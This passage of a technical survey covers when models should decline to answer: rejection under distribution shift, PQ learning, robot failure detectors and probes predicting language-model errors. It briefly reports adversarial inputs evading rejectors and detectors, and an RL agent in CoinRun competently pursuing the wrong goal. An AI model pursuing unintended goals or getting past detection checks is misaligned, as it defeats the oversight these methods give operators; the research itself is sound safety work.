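| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

With the full method, the model answers 56.1% of questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the softmax baseline. Using a failure predictor accounts for 5.4 points of the 7.8-point gain, and adding the outside questions accounts for only 2.4. At 90% accuracy, the model could answer more than twice as many questions with a perfect ranking as it does with the full method.

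Softmax confidence does badly here because the same confidence corresponds to different accuracy on different sources. Answers to which BERT gave a probability of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on outside questions. A single threshold treats the two alike, so it declines too few of the outside questions. When the test contained only SQuAD questions or only outside ones, the failure predictor had almost no advantage over softmax confidence. Much of the worse ranking in this experiment therefore comes from mixing familiar and unfamiliar questions.

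Declining every unfamiliar question also has a drawback, because the model would get many of them right. BERT correctly answered 81% of SQuAD questions and 40% to 48% of the questions in four of the five outside collections. On a test set that is half SQuAD, a perfect novelty detector would answer only that half, giving 50% coverage at 81% accuracy. That is slightly better than softmax confidence and clearly worse than the failure predictor, which can accept outside questions that look easy.

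The failure predictor also seems to contain a crude novelty score. Passage length varies greatly between collections, and removing it from the predictor's inputs cut coverage from 56.1% to 51.7%. Longer passages also contain more possible wrong answers, so novelty may explain only part of that drop.

The benefit depended on how similar the two outside collections were. TriviaQA and SearchQA both use web snippets, and training on one helped with the other. No collection helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. By analogy, scans from one unfamiliar scanner may help a hospital prepare for another with similar noise, but probably not for one with a new kind of fault.

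Other uses of computing time or labelled data can work as well as a failure predictor, or better. Running BERT 30 times with random parts of the network switched off and averaging the probabilities gave a coverage of 57.5% at 80% accuracy, without any outside data. Adding the failure predictor raised coverage to 60.0%. When Kamath and colleagues had labelled questions from the test source, training BERT on them worked better than training the failure predictor on them. A hospital that can label scans from its new scanner should probably use them to improve the base model first.

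### TrustLoRA: preparing for both kinds of shift

*TrustLoRA* changes the base model so that its own confidence becomes a better rejection score under both covariate and semantic shift. But training for one kind of shift can hurt rejection under the other.

Recognizing foggy images requires moving their features closer to those of clear images in the same class, while detecting unknown classes requires moving outliers away from every known class. Foggy images and outliers often overlap. In one test on CIFAR-100, fine-tuning on outliers made the model worse at detecting its own errors on corrupted images.

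*TrustLoRA* therefore learns the two skills separately. It freezes the network and adds a low-rank adapter, a small correction to a layer's weight matrix *W*:

output = (*W* + *BA*) × input

If *W* is 512 by 512, it contains 262,144 numbers. With a rank of 4, *B* is 512 by 4 and *A* is 4 by 512, so together they contain 4,096 numbers. The method fills *A* with random values and trains only *B*.

One adapter learns to give similar answers to an image and to randomly altered copies of it. The other learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it receives an outlier from a separate collection. The method then adds the two corrections:

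combined correction = (1 − α) × covariate adapter + α × semantic adapter

The user can change α later without retraining. The experiments use 0.5, and values from 0.4 to 0.6 worked about equally well. The rejector is a threshold on the adapted model's maximum softmax probability.

The table shows results for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on corrupted images mixed with images of unknown classes. Severity 3 is the heaviest of the three corruption levels tested. "Area" refers to the area under the risk-coverage curve, so lower is better.

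| Training | Severity 1: area | Severity 1: AUROC | Severity 3: area | Severity 3: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.056 | 0.895 | 0.123 | 0.846 |
| Covariate adapter only | 0.037 | 0.907 | 0.068 | 0.885 |
| Semantic adapter only | 0.044 | 0.935 | 0.101 | 0.909 |
| Both adapters | 0.029 | 0.937 | 0.057 | 0.916 |

Adding the covariate adapter to the semantic one barely changes the AUROC at severity 1, but it cuts the area by a third. Unlike AUROC, the area depends on how many errors the base model makes, so most of this gain probably comes from a more accurate base model rather than a better ranking. The test may also exaggerate the gain. It generally uses as many outliers as there are misclassified corrupted images, so if that number is set separately for each model, a more accurate model is also tested on fewer outliers.

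The advantage also held on subsets of ImageNet. With 200 classes and light frost added to the images, the area fell from 0.188 to 0.160. But the results only partly support the paper's claim that separate adapters outperform training on both goals together. On CIFAR-100, the adapters had a smaller area than joint training of the whole network at severity 1 (0.130 against 0.139) but a larger one at severity 2 (0.149 against 0.143).

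### Why familiar data are not enough

Kamath and colleagues and *TrustLoRA* both train on unfamiliar examples that may differ from the ones the system will receive. Franc and colleagues prove that some information or assumption about the outliers is necessary, because no algorithm given only familiar data, however much, can get close to the best rejection rule for every possible source of outliers.

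Suppose, for example, that half of a hospital's familiar scans are dark and half are bright, and that the base model reads both kinds perfectly. The system has to answer at least half of the familiar scans. Future outliers might all look like dark scans, or they might all look like bright ones.

1. The familiar data are identical in both futures, so the algorithm has to produce the same rejector for both.
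2. Suppose this rejector accepts a share *a* of dark scans and a share *b* of bright ones. To answer half of the familiar scans, *a* + *b* must be at least 1, so at least one of the two shares is 0.5 or more.
3. In the future where the outliers look like that group, the system answers at least half of them.
4. The best rule for that future declines the whole group and answers no outliers, while still answering half of the familiar scans.

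A million more familiar scans wouldn't help, because they contain no information about which future will happen. The theorem extends this to any set of candidate rules with at least two different rejectors.

The result concerns the worst case, though. A rejector trained only on familiar data can still do well on particular outliers, although the training data doesn't guarantee it. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) trained SelectiveNet, a network that learns to classify and reject together, on eight lower-case letters. On an equal mix of lower-case and upper-case letters, it rejected 46% of the inputs and had an error rate of 0.81%.

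### PQ learning

Unlabelled inputs can show which distribution shift has occurred. Suppose 50% of familiar scans look dark. If half of the incoming scans are outliers that all look dark, then 75% of incoming scans will look dark. POSCOD uses the same kind of evidence when it learns a likelihood ratio from a mixture of familiar and new inputs.

PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced, turns unlabelled inputs into a guarantee. *P* is the source of the training data and *Q* is the source of the new inputs, which can be any source at all. The algorithm receives *n* labelled examples from *P* and *n* unlabelled ones from *Q*, and it returns a classifier and a set of inputs that the classifier may answer. With probability at least 1 − δ:

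- the share of new inputs that the system answers wrongly is at most 2ε
- the share of familiar inputs that it declines is at most ε

where

ε = √(8*d* ln(2*n*) / *n*) + 8 ln(16/δ) / *n*

Here *d* is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that classifiers in the family can label in every possible way. For straight-line boundaries on nine features, *d* is 10.

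The algorithm, called Rejectron, works by looking for rival classifiers:

1. Train a classifier *h* on the labelled examples.
2. Find a rival in the same family that agrees with *h* on all the training examples but disagrees with it on as many of the new inputs as possible.
3. Decline every input on which the rival and *h* disagree.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs until no rival disagrees with *h* on more than a share ε of the new inputs.

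Suppose the classifier labels a nodule suspicious if it is larger than some cut-off. The largest harmless nodule in the training data measures 4 mm and the smallest suspicious one 8 mm, so the true cut-off could be anywhere in between. If many of the new scans show 6 mm nodules, two classifiers that both fit the training data can disagree about them, so Rejectron rejects those scans. If only a few do, Rejectron may accept them, because they can't add many errors.

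The guarantee holds because the true rule is itself a possible rival. When the algorithm stops, the true rule disagrees with *h* on at most a share ε of the new inputs used to choose the rivals, so *h* is wrong on at most that share. The bound doubles to 2ε for future inputs from *Q*. The system declines few familiar inputs because every rival agrees with *h* on all the training examples. Detectron also trains classifiers to disagree with the base model on a new batch, but Rejectron uses the disagreements to decide which inputs to decline.

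### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee requires the family of classifiers to contain one rule that is always right on both old and new data. It therefore covers a new scanner, but not changed guidelines or a patient whose disease is missing from the list of labels. If the best rule in the family is wrong on a share η of the inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that the error and rejection rates are both below √(η/8), which is 5% when η = 2%.

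It also takes a lot of data. With *d* = 10, δ = 0.05 and a million examples of each kind, ε is 0.034, so the system answers at most 6.8% of new inputs wrongly and declines at most 3.4% of familiar ones. With 10,000 of each, ε is 0.29 and the bound is almost useless. Large neural networks are far more flexible than this family, so the bound gives them no practical guarantee. A better proof could improve the constants but not the overall scaling, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that for some families the sum of the error and rejection rates must be at least proportional to √(*d*/*n*). Halving these rates therefore takes about four times as much data, whereas halving the error rate in ordinary learning without a shift takes about twice as much.

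The computing time depends on how hard it is to train one classifier. There are at most 1/ε rounds of rejection, or 29 in the case with a million examples, and each requires one more training run. To find a rival, the algorithm labels the new inputs with the opposite of *h*'s answers, keeps *h*'s answers for the training examples, and counts each training example *n* + 1 times, so that one error on a training example outweighs any gain on the new inputs. Training must then find the classifier in the whole family with the fewest errors on this data, which ordinary neural network training doesn't guarantee.

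The guarantee also differs from a limit on selective risk. The 6.8% is a share of all new inputs, so if the system answers only 20% of them, up to 34% of its answers could be wrong. And nothing prevents it from declining nearly everything that is new:

share of new inputs declined ≤ share of familiar inputs declined + distance between *P* and *Q*

The distance is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If a scanner's images never resemble the old ones, the distance is 1, and the system may decline every scan from that scanner. If the scanner serves one clinic, that clinic's patients do all the extra waiting. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where unequal rejection rates would do harm, and recommend collecting more representative data instead.

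### What this means for a failure predictor

The two theorems are compatible because they are about different problems. Franc and colleagues' algorithm is trained without outliers and has to come close to the best possible rejection rule, one that answers enough familiar inputs and as few outliers as possible. PQ learning is given the new inputs, assumes that the correct answer for any given input hasn't changed, and may decline as many new inputs as necessary. In the example with dark and bright scans, that assumption excludes the hard case, because an outlier that looks exactly like a familiar scan must have the same correct answer.

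The best rule has two parts, the conditional risk and the likelihood ratio. A failure predictor trained on familiar data can learn the conditional risk, but the theorem is about the likelihood ratio, which depends on outliers that the predictor hasn't seen. Meta-training gave large gains under simulated fog and rain, but it doesn't avoid this limit if it only rearranges familiar data. The detector in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* almost always matched or beat softmax confidence using familiar data alone. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, because beating a baseline on particular shifts is a much weaker goal than approaching the best rule for every source of outliers.

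PQ learning, by contrast, does not use past failures. In its basic setting, *h* gets every training example right, so a failure predictor would have no errors to learn from. Rejectron declines inputs for which the training data do not determine the answer, whether or not the base model has been wrong on similar inputs. The scar scan is the opposite case, because the training data cover it well and only the record of past errors suggests that the model may get it wrong.

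A hospital with a new scanner could use both ideas. It could collect a few weeks of unlabelled scans, train a classifier to tell them from the old ones, and send the scans that are clearly new to a radiologist. Goldwasser and colleagues used this simple version in experiments with letters, where a suitable threshold gave low error on the new data and few rejections of familiar letters. This version lacks the full guarantee, but the radiologist's readings supply the labels that the failure predictor needs for the new scanner. The old failure predictor can still handle the scans that look familiar. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to systems that take a series of actions.

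### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An attacker can search for one input that the model gets wrong and the rejector accepts, then submit it repeatedly. A rejector fixed in advance will accept every copy. Better rejection scores make such an input harder to find but don't help once the attacker has one.

Goldwasser and colleagues simulated this with the lower-case letters. They found one misclassified example of each letter and made 3,000 copies, each with a barely visible change to one pixel. These copies made up half of the test set. SelectiveNet, which had done well on upper-case letters, had a reported error rate of 76.78%. That is too high for the whole test set, because the other half was ordinary letters, on which SelectiveNet made almost no errors. The figure may describe the copies alone. Either way, SelectiveNet failed to reject most of the copies.

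Rejectron can defend against this because it chooses what to decline after the inputs arrive. Thousands of near-identical scans close to the classifier's boundary are suspicious as a group, even if each one looks ordinary. A version of the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the training data, the classifier and the algorithm, and can replace any of the inputs. The system still gets few inputs wrong and declines few of those the attacker left alone. This guarantee requires the same assumptions as before, and inputs must arrive in batches. That could work for a website that checks a day's uploads overnight, but not for an emergency department that can't wait for a batch.

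Without such a guarantee, it is risky to assume that a novelty score will detect an attack. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Carlini and Wagner examined ten proposed detectors of adversarial images and found ways to evade all of them.

An attacker may also want the system to reject inputs. PQ learning allows the system to reject every altered input, so a flood of strange scans could overwhelm the radiologists without causing a single wrong answer. Rabanser shows that a model's owner can misuse rejection too, by manipulating the model's uncertainty to hide errors or deny service while its accuracy stays high. For example, a lender could make its model appear unsure about certain applicants and then decline to give them an answer. As a defence, Rabanser proposes auditing the model's calibration and proving cryptographically that the audited model is the one in use.

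## Rejection in robots and language models

A classifier gives one answer per input, so its rejector makes one decision. A robot folding a towel chooses new movements many times during a run, and a language model writes its answer one token at a time, so their rejectors have to decide when to step in as well as whether to.

Small risks add up over a run. If a robot has a 99% chance of getting each of 100 steps right and can't recover from a mistake, it completes only about 37% of its runs. False alarms add up too. If a detector checks each run 100 times, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, it will stop about 99% of the runs that would have succeeded.

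Correctness is also harder to label. A robot's run usually gets one label, which doesn't show where it went wrong. A language model's answer can be hard to label even when it is one of a few options. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies models that pass text through the same layers several times, reports that 22.7% of 2,396 responses contained no answer its software could read. Scoring each response by its first final answer changed 77 of 1,745 correctness labels.

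### FAIL-Detect: training on successful runs only

Many robots learn by copying human demonstrations, nearly all of them successful. Failures are rarer and more varied. When one policy (the model that chooses a robot's actions) failed at the simple task of putting a square nut on a peg, it dropped the nut early or late, left it tilted in one of several directions, or never picked it up. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats failure detection as novelty detection. Its system, FAIL-Detect, learns what successful runs look like and raises an alarm when a run departs from them.

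They tried several novelty scores, and the most consistent was a new one called logpZO. It trains a network *f* on paths that lead from an observation *O* (camera features and joint positions) to random noise *Z*:

*f*(*O* + *s*(*Z* − *O*), *s*) ≈ *Z* − *O*

Here *s* runs from 0 to 1 and says how far along the path the input lies. The score of a new observation is

score = ‖*O* + *f*(*O*, 0)‖²

Xu and colleagues interpret *O* + *f*(*O*, 0) as the noise that corresponds to *O*, and expect it to look like ordinary noise if the observation is familiar. But at *s* = 0 the input contains no information about *Z*. If training draws the noise independently of the observation, as is usual, the best prediction is the average of *Z* − *O*, which is −*O* because the noise averages zero. The score is then close to 0 on familiar observations and rises when the network fails to reproduce −*O*. It is in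 effect a reconstruction error, although the network lacks an autoencoder's narrow middle layer.

The threshold changes during the run, because a score that is normal while the robot grasps an object may be strange while it waits:

threshold at time *t* = μₜ + *h* × *s*ₜ

The average score of successful runs at time *t* is μₜ, and *s*ₜ adjusts the width of the margin. To set *h*, the method takes another group of successful runs, finds the largest deviation in each, and picks a value that covers 95% of those runs. Using each run's largest deviation keeps false alarms from adding up over the steps. If new runs come from the same source, at most 5% of the successful ones should ever set off an alarm.

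The simulated tasks included placing a nut, passing a hammer between two arms and assembling a frame. To create a shift, Xu and colleagues raised the camera by 10 cm partway through a run. Two real robot arms also folded a towel and cleaned up a spill, sometimes with a towel that was crumpled or an unfamiliar colour.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. A detector could reach 76% by catching 57% of failures and stopping 5% of successes, or by catching 82% and stopping 30%. The 76% and 74% figures are averages that use the best-performing score in each case, so they are optimistic for anyone who has to choose a score beforehand.

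An alarm also has to come in time. An earlier method, STAC, draws 256 possible plans at every step and checks whether they agree with the plans from the step before. It took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 for logpZO, and usually raised its alarm after an average successful run would have finished.

The old thresholds worked nearly as well after the camera bump, but after the changes on the real robots most methods got worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues suggest that these runs were often slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. That may be reasonable for some jobs, but a hospital that only wants its towels folded would consider these flags false alarms.

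Resetting the threshold requires successful runs in the new setting, and having few of them limits how low a false-alarm rate the threshold can guarantee. If the alarm sounds only when a run scores higher than all *n* calibration runs, a new successful run has at most a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of setting it off. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 runs, the minimum for a 5% guarantee. For the crumpled towel, Xu and colleagues had only 13 runs for setting the width, so the strongest possible guarantee was about 7%.

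### SAFE: learning from failures on other tasks

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Such models succeed in 80–90% of runs on familiar tasks and 30–60% of runs on new ones, according to *SAFE* (2025). A detector that treats every new task as a failure would therefore stop many runs that would have succeeded.

SAFE is a failure predictor that learns from both successful and failed runs on several tasks. In its simpler version, a small network reads the features in the model's last layer at each step and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The running total of these numbers is the failure score *s*ₜ, and the training loss is

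*L* = Σ (*t* − *s*ₜ) over the steps of failed runs + Σ *s*ₜ over the steps of successful runs

The total can't exceed *t*, so training pushes it towards *t* in failed runs and towards 0 in successful ones. The engineer only has to label the outcome of each run, because every step of a failed run counts as failing, including those before anything went wrong.

This way of labelling also rewards the predictor for recognizing runs that are likely to fail later. On one simulated benchmark, it had flagged 40% of the runs that went on to fail by the end of their first step. The robot had hardly moved, so the predictor was probably responding to the instruction, the starting scene or the model's initial plan. Such an early warning is useful if a person can take over at that point. But the surgical-robot paper doesn't count alarms raised before the failure begins as detections, so the two papers'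 detection rates would not be comparable.

Elapsed time can also reveal whether a run succeeded. In one simulator, a run ends when the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues to the time limit. A detector that only counted steps would separate successes from failures perfectly. *SAFE* prevents this by scoring all runs of a task at the step where the shortest one ends.

The table gives AUROC on tasks the detectors were trained on and on tasks they had never seen. The simulation figures are averages over four combinations of model and benchmark. The real robot attempted 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. Three of the tasks were unseen.

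| Detector | Simulation, seen | Simulation, unseen | Robot, seen | Robot, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO, adapted | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Nearest neighbours, adapted | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| SAFE, simpler version | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

SAFE did only moderately better than guessing on the real robot's unseen tasks. If scores for failed and successful runs follow normal curves with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.87 catches about 62% of failures while stopping 10% of successful runs, and one with an AUROC of 0.64 catches about 22%. SAFE's lead over the nearest-neighbour score on these tasks is also smaller than the standard deviation across five ways of choosing the unseen tasks.

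The comparison doesn't show how much a detector gains from seeing failures, because the "adapted" novelty scores had seen them too. *SAFE* computes each one as

distance from successful runs − distance from failed runs

This gives the novelty scores access to the same labels as SAFE. The remaining difference is that SAFE learns which features to use.

SAFE sets its threshold with the same method as FAIL-Detect, using successful runs on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, it stopped a share of successful runs close to the chosen limit in two of five settings and above it in the other three. A failure predictor that ranks new runs fairly well can still raise too many alarms, because successful runs may score higher on a new task than on the familiar ones.

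### Filtering out harmless novelty

*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) introduces FIDeL, which detects novelty by comparing each observation with stored demonstrations. When an observation is unusual, a vision-language model assesses whether the change could cause the task to fail. It should flag a dropped cup, but not a new object at the edge of the table.

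This rule raises an alarm only when a run both looks unusual and threatens the task, so it should stop fewer successful runs than an either-or rule. But the second model can only remove alarms raised by the novelty detector. If a failure looks like the demonstrations, the novelty detector passes it and the second model never evaluates it. A robot that fails in familiar-looking situations, much as the base model fails on scar scans, would still need a failure predictor that can raise an alarm by itself.

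### Learning when to stop

Neither FAIL-Detect nor SAFE has a guarantee that covers a new environment. Goel and colleagues extend PQ learning to provide one for policies that imitate an expert. Their method needs recordings of what the expert saw and did in the training environment, but only of what the expert saw in the new one. For example, a carmaker might have full steering records from its own fleet but only dashcam footage from another city.

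The method, SeqRejectron, which Goel and colleagues propose, has three steps in its basic form:

1. Keep every policy in a chosen family that would have taken the expert's action at every step of the training recordings. Pick one of them to drive.
2. Use the recordings from the new environment to choose a small group of the others as validators.
3. Follow the driving policy until any validator would act differently, then stop.

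Suppose a hospital's delivery robot was trained only in empty corridors. The rules "drive on" and "drive on unless somebody is in the way" both fit its training. In a crowded corridor, the two rules call for different actions, so the robot stops.

A small group is enough, by symmetry. If *K* + 1 policies are drawn at random from the same pool and run on one recording, each is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the driving policy, so the last one drawn has at most a 1/(*K* + 1) chance of disagreeing strictly before all the others. With *K* = 19 this is 5%, by the same reasoning that gave 19 calibration runs. A result from game theory shows that some way of drawing validators works against every policy that fits the training data. So if the family contains the expert's own policy, the robot will usually stop before it first departs from what the expert would do.

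The guarantee is that the policy rarely stops in the training environment and that, in the new one, its expected cost before stopping is close to the expert's over the same steps. Applying Rejectron separately at every step would require an amount of data that grows with the square of the number of steps. SeqRejectron avoids this by checking whole runs, so the length of a run affects the data needed only through the highest total cost the run can have and, in some cases, the size of the family.

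The guarantees still require a lot of data. With a family of one million policies, 100,000 recordings from each environment and 95% confidence, the bounds allow stopping in 5.3% of training runs and an extra cost of 22% of the maximum. A million policies is a small family compared with a neural network's possible settings. The figures also ignore any error from computing the validators approximately, and they apply only if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. If the expert's actions are partly random, halving both bounds at the rate Goel and colleagues prove requires up to 32 times as many labelled recordings. They also prove that any method of this type needs at least about eight times as many in the worst case.

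The basic guarantee does not penalize stopping, so a policy that stops immediately in the new environment, before taking any action, incurs no penalty. As in PQ learning, the limit on how often the policy stops there depends on how much the two environments differ. The limit also includes an allowance for the policy's own actions, which can lead it into situations the expert would have avoided.

Goel and colleagues also analyse a version in which the expert takes over and finishes the run. This version includes the consequences of handing over too late, for example when a car is already skidding by the time the driver takes the wheel.

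One experiment used a simulated lunar lander, with 30 recorded landings in still air and 30 in wind. The validators were three policies that fitted the calm landings but disagreed most with the driving policy on the windy ones. At a suitable threshold, the system almost never handed control to an expert controller in still air but often did in wind, which improved its performance there. The validators were chosen by a simplified procedure, so the proofs don't cover this experiment. The expert was tuned to land in wind, which made it an ideal fallback.

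### After the robot stops

Most robots don't have such an expert available. They may stop, call a person or switch to a simpler controller that keeps them safe until help arrives. Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that a system should ask for help when it is uncertain, because people can't supervise every system constantly. A person may take too long to respond, so he suggests that the system do nothing or follow a cautious fallback policy in the meantime.

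The loss from stopping changes during a run. Suppose a robot has to pass a hammer from one arm to the other, and a failed transfer has a loss of 1. Stopping to call a person has a loss of 0.1 before the robot picks up the hammer, but stopping during the transfer has a loss of 0.5 because the robot may drop it. At a 30% risk of failure, a robot following Chow's rule would stop before the pickup but continue during the transfer. A full calculation would also include the option of continuing for a few steps and stopping later, when the robot has more information or a safer grip.

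Coverage becomes ambiguous too, because it can be measured in steps or in completed runs. A robot that hands over to a person at the last step of every run has handled almost all the steps but completed no runs. A hospital that wants to save staff time would care more about completed runs, because somebody has to walk to the robot each time it stops.

### An agent that pursues the wrong goal

Plaut reports an experiment on goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting. The agent played CoinRun, a platform game in which it jumps over walls and gaps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When Plaut and his collaborators put the coin in a random place, the agent jumped past it and ran to the right-hand wall. Getting the coin and running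 to the right had led to the same place in every training level, so the agent could not tell from training which goal was correct.

At each step, the agent could continue or ask for help. If it asked, a mentor that knew the right goal took control for the rest of the level. The researchers varied how readily each method asked and compared the methods' average rewards at the same rate of asking. The baseline randomly chose whether to ask at the start of each level.

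An ensemble and two versions of SVDD, a method that encloses the familiar data in a sphere, did no better than this baseline. The two best methods were much simpler. In one, the agent asked for help when the probability of its preferred action was low, which is equivalent to thresholding a classifier's maximum softmax probability. In the other, the agent asked for help with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of what it saw.

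The fixed probability works because the agent becomes more likely to have asked as time passes. At 1% per step, it has an 18% chance of having asked by step 20 and an 87% chance by step 200. An agent that collects the coin quickly therefore seldom asks, while one stuck at the wall almost certainly will. This rule's only advantage over the baseline is that it responds to elapsed time, the same clue that *SAFE* had to remove from its tests.

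That clue helps here because running to the wall does no harm. If pursuing the wrong goal were dangerous, the agent might do harm before it had taken suspiciously long. Plaut acknowledges this and describes all the methods as moderately successful at best.

He suggests that the novelty detectors failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than they usually have to detect. The new levels look almost the same as the training levels, but the change matters a great deal to the goal. A policy that fetches the coin and one that runs right both fit the training levels but disagree on the new ones, and SeqRejectron looks for this kind of ambiguity. CoinRun would be a good test for SeqRejectron, although the test would need recordings of an expert playing the new levels.

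### Predicting whether a language model will be right

For a language model, "unlike the training data" has no clear meaning. The training text covers an enormous range of subjects, and as Plaut notes, developers usually don't publish it. He therefore recommends rejecting inputs based on the model's uncertainty instead. Another option is to use a failure predictor, which estimates whether the model will get an input wrong.

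Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, predict whether an answer will be right before the model writes any of it. They run a question through the model, record the activations of one layer at the last word, and then let the model answer so that they can label the question. If μ₁ is the average activation vector for questions the model gets right and μ₀ the average for those it gets wrong, then

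*w* = μ₁ − μ₀

score(*x*) = (*x* − μ) · *w* / ‖*w*‖

where *x* is the activation vector for a new question and μ is the midpoint between the two averages. In an example with two activations, suppose the averages are (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then *w* is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A question at (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, so the model will probably get it right. Its second activation makes no difference, because both groups had the same average there.

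They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They derived the direction *w* from trivia questions alone, then applied it to other kinds of question. The baselines were the model's stated confidence and classifiers given only a numerical summary of the question's text. The table shows how much the direction's AUROC exceeded the best baseline's across the six models.

| Kind of question | Lead over the best baseline |
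|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | Slightly behind |
| Birth years of notable people | 10–22 points |
| Which country a city is in | 5–18 points |
| Olympic gold medals | 4–15 points |
| Simple sums | 28–39 points |
| School maths word problems | No method predicted well |

The text classifiers did slightly better on familiar questions but much worse on unfamiliar ones. They may have learned which trivia topics the model handles well, which wouldn't help much with arithmetic. The activations seem to reflect something more general about whether the model can answer a question correctly. Some models occasionally replied "I don't know" without being told they could, mostly on questions with low scores.

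The direction failed only on word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may have different directions in the activations. But arithmetic alone doesn't explain the failure, because the direction had its largest lead on simple sums. A word problem takes several steps, and the model hasn't carried out any of them when the probe makes its prediction.

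Long reasoning causes a similar problem in newer models. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also predicts success from activations before the answer begins. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.64 at the highest reasoning setting. A small neural network reached 0.76 on the same activations, so they still contained some of the information that the linear probe missed. But when predicting the model's success rate, the neural network lost more accuracy than the linear probe at high reasoning settings.

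A predictor can also learn how hard a question is without learning whether a particular answer is right. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* checks for this by comparing several answers to the same question. Across questions, a probe on hidden states recorded before the answer appeared predicted correctness better than a classifier that used only the words written so far, by 0.131 (interval 0.047 to 0.221). Among answers to the same question, the probe scored 0.655 and the text classifier 0.611, a difference that could be due to chance. A system can use such a probe to decide which questions to decline, but the probe may not help it choose the best of five attempts at one question. The test was small, with only about 30 wrong answers held out.

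### Adding a novelty score to a language model

There is no standard way to combine one of these probes with a novelty score. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested their probe alone but note that adding other features to the activations, as in the 2020 question-answering experiment, could improve it.

It helps to measure novelty against the trivia questions used to train the probe instead of the language model's training text. An engineer has those questions, so the comparison is easy. Word problems are probably familiar to the language model but very unlike trivia, so this novelty score could indicate that the probe's prediction is unreliable. However, sums and birth years are also unlike trivia, and the probe transferred to them better than any baseline did. A system that rejected everything unlike trivia would lose those answers too.

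The threshold is a separate problem, because each AUROC compares only questions of one kind and doesn't show whether a score of 0.5 means the same risk for birth years as for trivia. On a mixture of sources, the probe could have the same weakness that softmax confidence had in the 2020 experiment.

A small number of new labels may fix both problems. On trivia, 160 labelled questions were enough to find a fairly good direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540. A system could decline a new kind of question at first, have people grade a few hundred of the model's answers, and then fit a new direction and threshold. This may not work for word problems if the activations contain too little information about the answer before the reasoning starts. The predictor would then have to wait until the model had written part of its solution.
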